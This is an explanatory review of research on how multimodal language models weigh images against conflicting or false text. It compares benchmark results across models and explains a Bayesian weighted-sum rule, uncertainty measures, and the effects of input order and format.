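Accuracy doesn't separate a model that accepts the false claim from one that makes an unrelated mistake. For this reason Wang and colleagues also compute a Visual Robustness Score (VRS):

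VRS = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is accuracy, and R is the share of replies that don't match the false suggestion. A model with 60% accuracy that accepts the suggestion 30% of the time has R = 70% and a score of 64.6%. Every correct reply also avoids the suggestion, so neither R nor the score can be lower than A. The score gives partial credit for wrong replies that don't match the suggestion, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a penalty for following text.

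Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, found a much larger effect in one model. They took 499 images of strange scenes and had Gemini 3 Flash write a question about each one, with an obvious but wrong answer, and a sentence supporting that answer. In April and May 2026 they put these to six models:

| Model | Correct with image only | Correct with image and false text |
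|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.1 was the only model that did worse with the false text. The other five improved, which would not be expected if text simply overrode images. The prompt with the false text also included an instruction to prioritize the image, which the image-only prompt lacked, so the instruction may explain some of the gain. The false sentence may also have drawn the models' attention to the relevant part of the scene.

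GPT-5.1's result depended heavily on the source of the text. When Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write the false sentences for 100 of the strange images instead, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. On the original sentences, it reached 84.2% when it first described the image without seeing the text and a second call then compared the description with the text, so it could get the necessary information from most of the images. However, Lai and Huang prompted the second call to favour a confident description, and some of the improvement came from that instruction.

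*When Prompts Mislead* (Park and Park, 2026) tested FundusExpert-1B, a one-billion-parameter model that specialises in photographs of the retina. The model had to say whether each of 100 photographs showed haemorrhages or drusen (yellow deposits). It was right on 58% of the plain photographs and on 75% when software had outlined the lesion. With the outlines in place, a sentence naming the correct finding raised accuracy to 85%, and one naming the wrong finding lowered it to 46%. Since there were only two possible answers, the model gave the text's wrong answer on about 54 photographs, compared with 25 wrong answers without the sentence.

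Asking the model to describe the lesions step by step reduced its accuracy to 36%, and it recognised only 4 of the 50 haemorrhages. Park and Park present this as a case study of one model. On the plain photographs it had already missed two thirds of the haemorrhages, so it often had little image evidence to weigh against the text.

### Models that mostly follow the image

The clearest image-following results come from omni-modal models, which accept sound as well as images and text. *Beyond Text-Dominance*, published in April 2026, tests ten of them on 1,000 examples. Each combines an image, a sound clip and a short sentence (such as "the bird is squawking") from three different categories, for example animals, vehicles and musical instruments. The model chooses the option that best describes what the example is mainly about.

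When given an image, text and a sound clip, eight of the ten models chose the option that matched the image more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so on 82% of items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image on 72% and the text on 7%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text 52% of the time. When the researchers left out the sound clip, all ten models chose the image more often than the text. Adding sound therefore reversed the order of image and text for those two models, although every model chose the sound on fewer than 21% of the three-way items.

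Some models that don't process sound also follow the image. In tests that Lee and colleagues ran with pictures of text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the image, while the LLaVA models leaned towards the typed words.

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about omni-modal models. Their items start with a video, a sound clip and a written passage that all depict the same thing, such as a guitar being played. The question requires the model to recognise the subject and recall a fact about it. The researchers then replace one or more of the inputs with material about something else, in every possible combination, and one of the five answer options lets the model decline to answer. These are the average accuracies of ten models on the half of the benchmark with AI-generated video and sound:

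| Inputs that still show the original subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video, sound and text | 90.0% |
| Video and text | 89.3% |
| Sound and text | 83.9% |
| Video and sound | 70.5% |
| Text only | 79.6% |
| Video only | 68.7% |
| Sound only | 36.4% |
| None (declining is nearly always correct) | 52.6% |

Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, or about 22% of the original accuracy, while replacing the video lowered it by 6.1 points, or about 7%. Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that most models rely disproportionately on text.

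### How two measures of dominance can disagree

The size of this text advantage depends a lot on how it is measured. When the text was false, the models still gave the answer that the video and sound supported on 70.5% of items. When the video was false, they gave the answer that the text and sound supported on 83.9%. But if the same replies are measured by lost accuracy, false text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, more than three times the 6.1-point drop from false video.

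Comparing losses exaggerates the difference because each figure is subtracted from a ceiling of 90%. If the models had scored slightly higher with the false video, 88% instead of 83.9%, the lead in answers would grow from 13 points to 17.5, but the ratio of the losses would rise from about 3 to almost 10.

Al Nazi and colleagues also calculate Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. It averages how much accuracy rises when an input becomes truthful, over every order in which the three inputs could do so. Applied to the averages in the table, it gives for text:

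(79.6 − 52.6)/3 + (89.3 − 68.7)/6 + (83.9 − 36.4)/6 + (90.0 − 70.5)/3 ≈ 27 points

The same calculation gives about 15 points for video and −4 for sound. By this measure, text contributes less than twice as much as video. The starting point of 52.6% mostly reflects how often models decline to answer when text, video and sound all disagree, which is a different skill from recognising what the input contains.

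The choice of measure explains differences in size, but not why some models lean towards the image in one study and the text in the other. Both studies tested MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, it chose the image's option more than half the time, against both text and sound. In the Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark, it lost 29% of its accuracy when the text was replaced and 10% when the video was replaced.

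The material probably accounts for much of this. The text in *Beyond Text-Dominance* is one short templated sentence. Al Nazi and colleagues used narrative passages by human writers, and they acknowledge that the richness of these passages probably explains part of the text advantage. In their checks, people recognised the subject about equally well from the video (94.5%), the passage (94.4%) and the sound (93.1%), but inputs that are equally clear to people may not be equally strong evidence for a model.

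The questions differ too. A model asked what an example is "mainly about" could reasonably treat the image as the example and the sentence as a comment on it, but a question about the number of strings on a guitar doesn't suggest that reading.

Accuracy also falls when a model's reply follows none of the inputs. The models declined to answer about 4% of the questions when all three inputs agreed and about 10% when one of them was false. *Beyond Text-Dominance* counts only choices between the inputs, so it leaves out such replies.

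### Results by model

As of early October 2026, there appear to be no published conflict tests of the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4. Basavaraj and Chandel tested the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it belongs to Google's lighter line of models.

The table sets selected results side by side. "Correct" means that the model gave the answer the image supported despite false text.

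| Model | Test | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Deng and colleagues, photographs | Text | 85.5% text preference ratio |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Deng and colleagues, photographs | Image | 29.2% text preference ratio |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Deng and colleagues, mathematical figures | Text | 70.2% text preference ratio |
| Claude Sonnet (2024) | Deng and colleagues, photographs | Image | 9.6% text preference ratio |
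| GPT-4o mini | Zhang, Ding and colleagues, one persuasive message | Text | 16.3% correct, from 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zhang, Ding and colleagues, one persuasive message | Image | 84.6% correct, from 100% |
| Seed 1.6 | Wang and colleagues, level 3, multiple choice | Evenly split | 50.7% correct |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Wang and colleagues, level 3, multiple choice | Image | 95.4% correct |
| GPT-5.1 | Lai and Huang, text by Gemini 3 Flash | Text | 7.9% correct |
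| GPT-5.1 | Lai and Huang, text by GPT-4o | Image | 68.0% correct |
| FundusExpert-1B | Park and Park, outlined lesions | Text, slightly | 46% correct, from 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Beyond Text-Dominance*, three-way conflict | Image | 72% image, 7% text |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | *Beyond Text-Dominance*, three-way conflict | Image | Over 50% image |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Al Nazi and colleagues, one input replaced | Text | 29% of accuracy lost with false text, 10% with false video |

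## How evidence strength and weighting together decide the answer

When text and image conflict, some models mostly follow the text, others mostly follow the image, and several switch between the two depending on the task. Barua and colleagues argue that one rule can produce all of these patterns. Under this rule, a model starts with a prior and adds the evidence from the text and the image, giving one more weight than the other. They borrowed the rule from research on human perception, where psychologists also began by asking which of two senses dominates.

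### Human senses in conflict

When two senses conflict, which one dominates depends on the conditions. Irvin Rock and Jack Victor studied conflicts between sight and touch in 1964, and early explanations of such conflicts held that one sense dominates the other. Ventriloquism fits that idea, because people can hear a voice as coming from a moving mouth when the sound comes from somewhere else. But in 1983 Morton Heller found that touch dominated when people's vision was blurry.

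Bayesian models of perception, which Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested on sight and touch in 2002, can explain both results. In these models, people combine the senses and weight each by its reliability, usually defined as one divided by the variance of its errors. Suppose someone sees a block as 50 mm wide and feels it as 56 mm wide. If sight is three times as reliable as touch in clear air, the best estimate is (3 × 50 + 56) / 4 = 51.5 mm, close to what the person sees. If thick fog makes sight only a third as reliable as touch, the best estimate is (50 + 3 × 56) / 4 = 54.5 mm, close to what the person feels. An experimenter who recorded only which sense the estimate was closer to would report sight in clear air and touch in fog, although the person used the same rule both times.

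People don't always match this ideal. In 2003, Battaglia and colleagues found a systematic bias towards vision, and in 2010, Schwartz found that listeners differ in how they weight sound against sight. Researchers could capture both departures by adding parameters to the same framework.

A question with two possible answers, such as grey or blue, needs a slightly different version because the answers have no useful average. In that version, an unreliable input provides weak evidence and so adds little to the total.

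### Deriving the rule

Take the sky example again, with a passage t that supports grey and a photograph v that supports blue. The quantity to explain is the model's log-odds when it has both inputs:

joint log-odds = log [ P(grey | t, v) / P(blue | t, v) ]

The vertical bar means "given". The model also has the question throughout, but the formulas leave it out. Bayes' rule expresses the probability of an answer given the evidence through the probability of the evidence given the answer:

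P(grey | t, v) = P(t, v | grey) × P(grey) / P(t, v)

The same holds for blue. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(t, v), and taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

joint log-odds = log [ P(t, v | grey) / P(t, v | blue) ] + log [ P(grey) / P(blue) ]

The last term is the prior. The other term still treats the passage and the photograph as one piece of evidence. To split it, Barua and colleagues assume that, given the answer, the model treats the two inputs as independent, so that P(t, v | grey) = P(t | grey) × P(v | grey), and likewise for blue. This gives one term for each input:

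joint log-odds = log [ P(t | grey) / P(t | blue) ] + log [ P(v | grey) / P(v | blue) ] + prior

Researchers can't observe these two terms directly, but they can give the model the passage without the photograph. The same derivation then gives:

log-odds with the passage alone = log [ P(t | grey) / P(t | blue) ] + prior

So the passage's term equals the log-odds with the passage alone minus the prior, which is the text evidence. The image evidence comes out the same way, and the result is a prediction with nothing left to fit:

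joint log-odds = text evidence + image evidence + prior

In the earlier example the prior was −1.39, the text evidence 2.77 and the image evidence −1.55. They add up to −0.17, so a model that followed this equation would give grey a probability of about 46%. Barua and colleagues call such a model calibrated, because each input moves its log-odds by the same amount whether it appears alone or with the other input.

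The model in the example was not calibrated, since it gave grey a probability of 80% with both inputs. To allow for such cases, Barua and colleagues add another assumption, that the model multiplies each kind of evidence by a weight that stays the same across items:

joint log-odds = text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence + prior

The integration bias is the text weight divided by the image weight. One item can't determine it, because different pairs of weights can produce the same result. In the example, a text weight of 1 and an image weight of 0 give 80%, but so do weights of about 1.28 and 0.5. Researchers therefore have to estimate the weights from many items with evidence of different strengths.

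The independence assumption is about how the model treats its inputs, which may well be related. For example, a caption by someone who had seen only the photograph adds little information to it. A model that allowed for this would give the caption less weight when the photograph was also present, and the simple sum would not describe how it combines the two.

### How well the rule predicts

Barua and colleagues tested the rule on 2,765 items: 1,000 questions about scanned documents, 1,000 about everyday photographs and 765 about real-world scenes. They reused Deng and colleagues' false passages for the documents and photographs, and generated new ones for the scenes with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They ran four open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

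Barua and colleagues weakened the images with six levels of blur, from none to a radius of 32 pixels, and weakened the passages by replacing between 0% and 100% of the words with random ones, also in six steps. Combining these gives 36 versions of each item. They estimated the weights from the 11 versions that damage at most one input, separately for each model and each of the three sets. They then predicted the log-odds for the 25 versions that damage both inputs, on items that were not used in the fitting. If damage to the image changed how a model weighted the passage, the rule should fail on these versions.

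They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. They also compared the rule with four alternatives. One uses only the log-odds from the input that makes the model more confident on its own. Another is the calibrated sum without weights. The other two are more flexible versions of the rule. One lets the strength of the image evidence change the text weight, and the other adds a constant and a free weight for the prior.

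| Prediction rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident input only | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Sum without weights | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Weighted sum | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum with interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum, free prior and constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The weighted sum did much better than picking the more confident input, so these models seem to blend their inputs. It also did much better than an unweighted sum. Letting the inputs interact improved R² by at most 0.001, which supports the independence assumption as an approximation.

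Letting the weight on the prior vary made a noticeable difference only for Qwen3.5-4B. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1, and the other three models came close to that, but Qwen3.5-4B's weight was only 0.53 to 0.66.

The weighted sum fits Gemma3-4B least well, and a more complicated formula doesn't seem to help. Barua and colleagues also trained a random forest, which can learn interactions and curves, on the same three measurements. Fitted on all 36 versions, it reached 0.674 for Gemma3-4B, against 0.672 for the weighted sum. The rest of that model's behaviour therefore probably depends on something that measurements with one input at a time don't capture, or on noise in those measurements.

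If the weights belong to the model, they should also hold for other kinds of damage. To check this, Barua and colleagues blacked out a random share of each image's pixels instead of blurring it. They also had a language model rewrite each passage in five increasingly vague versions, without garbling any words. The skier passage first describes a clearly visible Rossignol logo, then partial lettering, then a well-known French brand, and finally the race with no brand at all.

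The weights from the blur and word-replacement experiment predicted the results with an R² of 0.68 to 0.85. When Barua and colleagues fitted weights to the new data instead, R² rose by at most 0.021. The integration bias also changed little, with a median change of 4.5% and a maximum under 10% across 21 combinations of model and question set, including three larger models.

### Weighting the image more and still following the text

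When the prior is close to zero, the rule reduces to a simple comparison. The model sides with the text if

(text evidence / image evidence) × (text weight / image weight) > 1

using the sizes of the evidence without their signs. The table gives both ratios for undamaged inputs, with their product in the last column.

| Model | Questions | Evidence ratio | Integration bias | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
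| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Documents | 1.36 | 1.06 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Photographs | 1.40 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Scenes | 2.66 | 1.44 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Photographs | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | Documents | 1.58 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | Photographs | 1.41 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | Scenes | 3.77 | 1.27 | 4.8 |
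| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Documents | 1.86 | 0.65 | 1.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Photographs | 2.83 | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Scenes | 3.07 | 0.56 | 1.7 |

Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weight image evidence more heavily than text evidence on all three sets, but the product is above 1 in five of their six rows. On the scenes, Qwen3.5-4B's text evidence averages 4.77 and its image evidence averages −1.65. Multiplying these by their weights of 0.48 and 0.71 gives 2.27 for the text and −1.17 for the image. With an average prior of −0.10, the total is about +1, so on an average item the model gives the text's answer a probability of roughly 73%.

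The same model leans towards the image on documents and towards the text on scenes. Its integration bias is almost the same in both, but the evidence ratio doubles from 1.44 to 2.88, so the model can switch sides without changing its strategy. Similarly, the models tested by Pezeshkpour and colleagues may have turned from formulas to plots as the formulas became more complicated because harder formulas provided weaker evidence. Alternatively, the models may weight text less on harder problems. Barua and colleagues point out that measuring the text and image evidence at each level of difficulty would separate the two explanations.

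Some of the values depend on how the researchers estimate the weights. When Barua and colleagues fitted the rule to each item version's average instead of to individual items, the integration bias on scenes fell from 1.44 to 1.09 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 1.27 to 0.95 for Gemma3-4B. The values for Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash barely changed. So the evidence that some models underweight text is firmer than the evidence that others overweight it.

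Larger models from the same families weight images at least as heavily as the smaller ones do. The integration bias is 0.97 to 1.03 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.80 to 0.90 for Gemma3-12B. Qwen3.5-9B has about the same values as the 4B version. Text evidence is still stronger than image evidence for all three, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.4.

Stronger text evidence may not explain all of the "blind faith in text", though. Barua and colleagues used many of the same passages as Deng and colleagues but none of the same models. For the LLaVA-NeXT family, which trusted false text the most, there is separate evidence that the weights also matter.

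### The same equation on another benchmark

In a preprint, Basavaraj and Chandel tested the additive equation on four open models, using 2,000 of the 200,000 items in their benchmark GIB-200K. They measured the text evidence by showing each model the misleading document with a blank grey image. They used three levels of blur and asked each question with the two options in both orders.

Asking twice also gives an estimate of how noisy the measurements are. Noise makes the fitted weights too small, because part of the variation in the measured evidence has no effect on the answer. A correction for this was tested on simulated models with known weights. With heavy noise and true weights of 0.7 for the image and 1.6 for the text, ordinary regression gave 0.45 and 1.20, and the corrected method gave 0.70 and 1.64.

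| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Integration bias | Trust Index | R² without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 3.72 | 0.56 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-Qwen-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 2.71 | 0.50 |

LLaVA-1.6, also called LLaVA-NeXT, gives text evidence 23% more weight than image evidence. Strong passages are therefore probably not the whole reason that family followed false text so often.

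Of the two LLaVA models, the smaller has the stronger integration bias towards text, but the larger has the higher Trust Index, meaning that its average log-odds favour the text more. A team that measured only the Trust Index would therefore pick the wrong model as the one that overweights text.

All eight weights are below 1, so each input moves these models less in combination than it does alone. Nearly all of Barua and colleagues' weights are also below 1. Noise may partly explain their low weights, because their image weights for photographs and scenes rose to between 0.84 and 1.12 when they fitted averages. But Basavaraj and Chandel corrected for noise and still found weights below 1, so the shortfall is probably real in the models they tested.

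The R² values in the table apply only to the unweighted sum, which predicts poorly here, as it did for Barua and colleagues. Basavaraj and Chandel don't report how well the weighted rule predicts or test it on unseen combinations of damage, so their study supports the need for weights but gives less evidence for the additive form. They also compressed the three larger models to 4 bits per parameter to save memory and didn't compare them with the uncompressed versions.

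Gemini 3.8 Flash's interface provides no probabilities, so its weights couldn't be estimated. The model's accuracy on 500 items fell from 96.8% with a correct document to 60.2% with a false one, and it gave the false document's answer on 33.8% of items. Without measurements from each input alone, these numbers can't show whether the model overweights text or the documents are just convincing.

### Relative uncertainty

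*When Modalities Conflict* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It uses images of coloured shapes on a white background and makes the target harder to see by shrinking it, covering part of it or adding other shapes. The text names a different colour, either directly ("The square is blue") or through a puzzle, such as saying that the square is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. The dataset has 400 groups, each with 14 images and three texts that can be paired in any combination.

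The uncertainty measure is entropy, which is higher when the model spreads probability over more answers:

H = −Σ P(answer) × log P(answer)

A model that gives one colour a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, while an even split gives 0.69. With H_t measured from the text alone and H_v from the image alone, the relative uncertainty of an item is:

relative uncertainty = 2 × (H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

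Relative uncertainty runs from −2, when only the image leaves the model uncertain, to +2, when only the text does. If the text gives an entropy of 0.33 and the image 0.69, the relative uncertainty is about −0.7.

For all six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, the share of text answers fell steadily as the relative uncertainty of the text rose. The point where a model's share crossed 50%, called the balance point, is the study's measure of the model's inherent preference. It was below zero for the Qwen models, which followed the text half the time only when the text was clearly the easier input. For the LLaVA models, it was close to zero or above.

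Ranking models by how often they follow the image can reverse their order of preference for images, because the count also depends on how easy each image and text is for the model. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but it was also better at reading these images, so more items favoured the image to begin with. Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point and kept following the image on items where the text was considerably easier, which suggests that it had the stronger preference for images.

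*Beyond Fixed Biases*, which uses the same framework, reports that the downward trend holds with other measures of uncertainty. It also finds that fine-tuning a model to prefer one input works better when the training items are near the balance point. Training on items where one input clearly dominates didn't generalise.

The additive rule predicts a steady fall in text-following, since an input that leaves the model uncertain usually provides weak evidence. But a model that tends to pick its more confident input could produce a similar curve. Barua and colleagues' comparison of prediction rules is better evidence for blending, because picking the more confident input predicted the log-odds much less accurately than blending did.

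The balance point and the integration bias measure different things. Qwen2.5-VL has a balance point on the image side for coloured shapes, but Barua and colleagues estimate that the 3B version overweights text on photographs and that the 7B version is about neutral. The large difference between coloured shapes and photographs may partly explain this. Entropy also ignores the prior, so it can't distinguish an input that made the model confident from one that matched an answer it already favoured. Relative uncertainty divides by the total entropy, so entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same value as 0.5 and 1.5, although the model is almost certain from either input in the first case and far from certain in the second.

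### A blurred image loses influence before it loses accuracy

*Beyond Modality Preference* blurred the images in a set of conflict items in three steps and tested a Qwen3 model on each image alone and with a contradicting text.

| Blur | Correct from the image alone | Follows the image in the conflict | Follows the text in the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.40% | 47.25% | 42.20% |
| Level 1 | 84.10% | 40.00% | 49.25% |
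| Level 2 | 77.35% | 14.10% | 73.95% |
| Level 3 | 65.10% | 3.20% | 84.65% |

At the heaviest blur, the model could still answer almost two thirds of the questions from the image, but it followed the image on only 3% of the conflicts.

The additive rule makes this less surprising. Suppose the prior is zero, both weights are 0.8 and the text evidence is 4. A clear image with evidence of −4.5 narrowly outweighs the text, because 0.8 × (4 − 4.5) = −0.4. Blur then reduces the image evidence to −1.5. From the image alone, the model still gives the correct answer a probability of 82%. With both inputs, its log-odds are 0.8 × (4 − 1.5) = +2, and it gives the text's answer a probability of 88%. Accuracy from the image alone depends only on the sign of the evidence, so an image can lose most of its evidence with little loss in accuracy. The outcome of a conflict also depends on the size of the evidence.

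The switch comes earliest where the answer depends on fine detail. On the documents, a blur of 2 pixels was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's, whereas the change was gradual on photographs and scenes. Barua and colleagues attribute this to small print, which even mild blur makes unreadable. They had shrunk every image to roughly the same number of pixels, which cut the pixel count of the average document scan by a factor of about 15 and probably left the print close to unreadable before any blur was added.

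Relying more on the text when the image is blurred is sensible, and it does harm in these tests only because the text is false. Basavaraj and Chandel tested a simple safeguard that discards the documents and uses the image-only answer whenever the documents change the model's answer. It raised accuracy by 19 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, when the document was false, but lowered it by 47 to 53 points when the document was correct and the image was heavily blurred.

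Blurring an image also lowers accuracy more when the model needs the image to choose between documents. With one correct document, InternVL3-8B scored 97% on heavily blurred photographs, and the blur did no harm because the document contained the answer. With a clear photograph and 20 false documents added to the correct one, it scored 49%. Basavaraj and Chandel report that blur and false documents together lowered accuracy by 43 points more than the sum of their separate effects, which implies an accuracy of about 10% with both. This doesn't contradict the additive rule, which adds log-odds, not accuracies.

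### When the prior is strong

In Barua and colleagues' experiments, the average prior was usually small because most questions asked about details no model could know in advance, such as an invoice number. The researchers didn't vary the prior separately from the evidence. Counterfactual images, which show familiar things in an impossible or unusual form, test the prior more directly.

In *Seeing or Knowing*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,049 such images, including the Eiffel Tower in a desert and a watermelon with a red rind. For each image, they wrote a sentence stating what it shows. They gave a model either the image or the sentence, told it to use only that evidence or to ignore it, and asked a question whose usual answer contradicts the evidence. They tested two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4.

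| Instruction | Evidence as a sentence | Evidence as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Use the evidence | 73.9% followed it | 45.7% followed it |
| Ignore the evidence | 69.5% gave the usual answer | 68.9% gave the usual answer |

The models were about equally good at ignoring either kind of evidence, so the whole difference comes from how well they use it. Li and colleagues describe the sentences as an upper bound rather than a fair comparison, because each sentence states the unusual fact outright and the model only has to repeat or apply it.

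The rule shows how a strong prior can produce this gap. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to a horse having four legs, so its log-odds for five legs are about −4.6. A photograph of a five-legged horse that raises the log-odds by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20, leaves them at −1.6, and the model still answers four. A sentence that raises them by 7 leaves them at +2.4, and the model answers five. Each case has only one piece of evidence, so the integration bias plays no role, and the photograph fails because its evidence is too weak to overcome the prior.

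Image evidence can be weak even if the image vectors contain the necessary detail. Li and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw pictures from three models' last-layer image vectors. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, so it could not have learned to draw extra legs. On pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, the models scored close to zero when asked to count, but two annotators could see the wrong number in 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures. Image evidence in the rule therefore means how far the image moves the answer, which can be much less than the information the model holds about the image.

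Before fine-tuning, the models mostly kept to their priors on questions about counts, weights, places and times, but mostly followed the image on colours and sizes. The advantage of sentences over images grew with model size in all three families. On a stricter measure, which requires the model to follow both instructions on the same item, the advantage for Qwen3.5 rose from 18 percentage points at 4 billion parameters to 56 points at 9 billion.

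### What the rule leaves open

The rule describes a model's answers but not the computation that produces them. Attention can mix image and text at any layer, and Barua and colleagues claim only that the outcome is close to a weighted sum. They also can't derive the weights, so they have to fit them for each model and each kind of question. The integration bias of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, ranges from 1.06 on documents to 1.45 on photographs, so someone who measured it on one task could misjudge it on another.

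The log-odds are approximate, because averaging over the tokens of each answer doesn't give the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. Barua and colleagues also placed the image before the passage and the question throughout the main experiment, so the weights may partly reflect that order.

The most important gap is that Barua and colleagues tested only damage that removes evidence from an input (blur, blacked-out pixels, random words and vague wording). None of it makes an image support a wrong answer more strongly than a clear photograph supports the right one, so the fit covers image evidence from about zero up to the strength of ordinary pictures. They list adversarial attacks among the causes of conflicting inputs but didn't test any, so the weights may not hold for attacked images.

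## How input order, format and preprocessing change the preference

Barua and colleagues found stable weights when they varied the strength of each input and kept the rest of the prompt constant. Lee and colleagues instead gave 13 models the same passages as typed text and as pictures of that text, in both orders, and the preferred input often changed. They conclude that modality preference is more an artefact of the test setup than a fixed property of a model.

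### The same passage as text and as a picture

Lee and colleagues used two datasets. In ConflictQA, a language model wrote a separate passage supporting each answer. NQ-SWAP uses real passages in which its creators replaced the answer with another name. In the simpler test, a model sees one passage that contradicts what it remembers, either as text or as a picture of that text. The gap in this test compares how often the model adopts the passage's answer in each format, and a positive value means the picture was more persuasive.

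Nine of the 13 models had a positive gap on each dataset, but most of the gaps were small. On ConflictQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +42.9, following the picture on about 53% of items and the typed passage on about 21%. The six open models with positive gaps all scored below 5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only +4.1 because it followed the passage most of the time in both formats (about 89% as a picture and 82% as typed text). The two LLaVA models had negative gaps on both datasets, reaching −34.2 for the 7B version on NQ-SWAP. GPT-4o's gap went from +9.8 on ConflictQA to −14.7 on NQ-SWAP.

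Image and text don't compete in this test, so the integration bias plays no part. A positive gap means that the same words influenced the model more as a picture than as typed text. Barua and colleagues found that text was stronger evidence than photographs, but a picture of a passage contains the answer as explicitly as the typed version does.

Poor reading doesn't explain the negative gaps. Lee and colleagues asked three models to transcribe the pictures, and the transcripts matched the originals almost perfectly. LLaVA-v1.6-7B scored above 99 out of 100 for transcription, although it followed the pictures less often than the typed text.

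Format also matters when a model has to find the right passage among several. Language models often overlook a relevant passage in the middle of a long prompt. Lee and colleagues put the right passage among nine irrelevant ones and found that models answered better when that passage was shown as a picture. When it was in the middle, showing it as a picture raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.6 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference answer. The nine other passages were typed, though, so the picture may have helped partly because it stood out.

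### Swapping the order

The harder test gives the model two passages, one as typed text and the other as an image, that contradict each other and what the model learned in training. The table shows the gap on ConflictQA for eight of the models in both orders, and the share of items on which the model switched sources when the order changed.

| Model | Picture first | Typed text first | Items that switched |
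|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79.4 | +84.6 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.8 | +63.4 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | +4.4 | −19.1 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69.0 | +73.8 | 60% |
| OmniVinci | −64.7 | +86.6 | 67% |
| InternVL3-8B | −93.0 | +58.8 | 67% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.6 | −85.7 | 1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −95.5 | −94.9 | 0% |

Swapping the order of the image and text reversed the preference of 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 of the 13 on NQ-SWAP. Most of these models shifted towards whichever source came last.

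The count of models that changed sign on NQ-SWAP may be too low. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the picture first, Lee and colleagues report a normalised gap of +33.1 but a plain difference of −20.2 points. The normalised gap is the plain difference divided by a positive number, so the two must have the same sign. If the negative figure is right, the count is seven.

Sign changes are also a crude measure of the effect of input order. On NQ-SWAP, OmniVinci's gap moved only from +0.9 to −0.8, which counts as a reversal, yet the model switched sources on 34% of the items. Claude's gap stayed positive, but Claude switched on 21%. An average gap near zero can therefore hide many items where input order decided the answer.

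Many of the open models switched less often on NQ-SWAP than on ConflictQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that format and order matter more when the passages differ more. Once the answers are masked, the original and altered passages are identical in 97.9% of NQ-SWAP pairs and in no ConflictQA pairs. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in where the passages came from, and Lee and colleagues did not vary similarity on its own.

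### Opposite results on order

Deng and colleagues reported the opposite order effect. Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when the text came before the image, whether the passage was accurate, false or irrelevant. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same evidence, different judgments*, attribute this to the prompt layout. Deng and colleagues had swapped the positions of the image and a block that contained the passage, the task description and a warning that the text might be wrong, so the instructions moved too.

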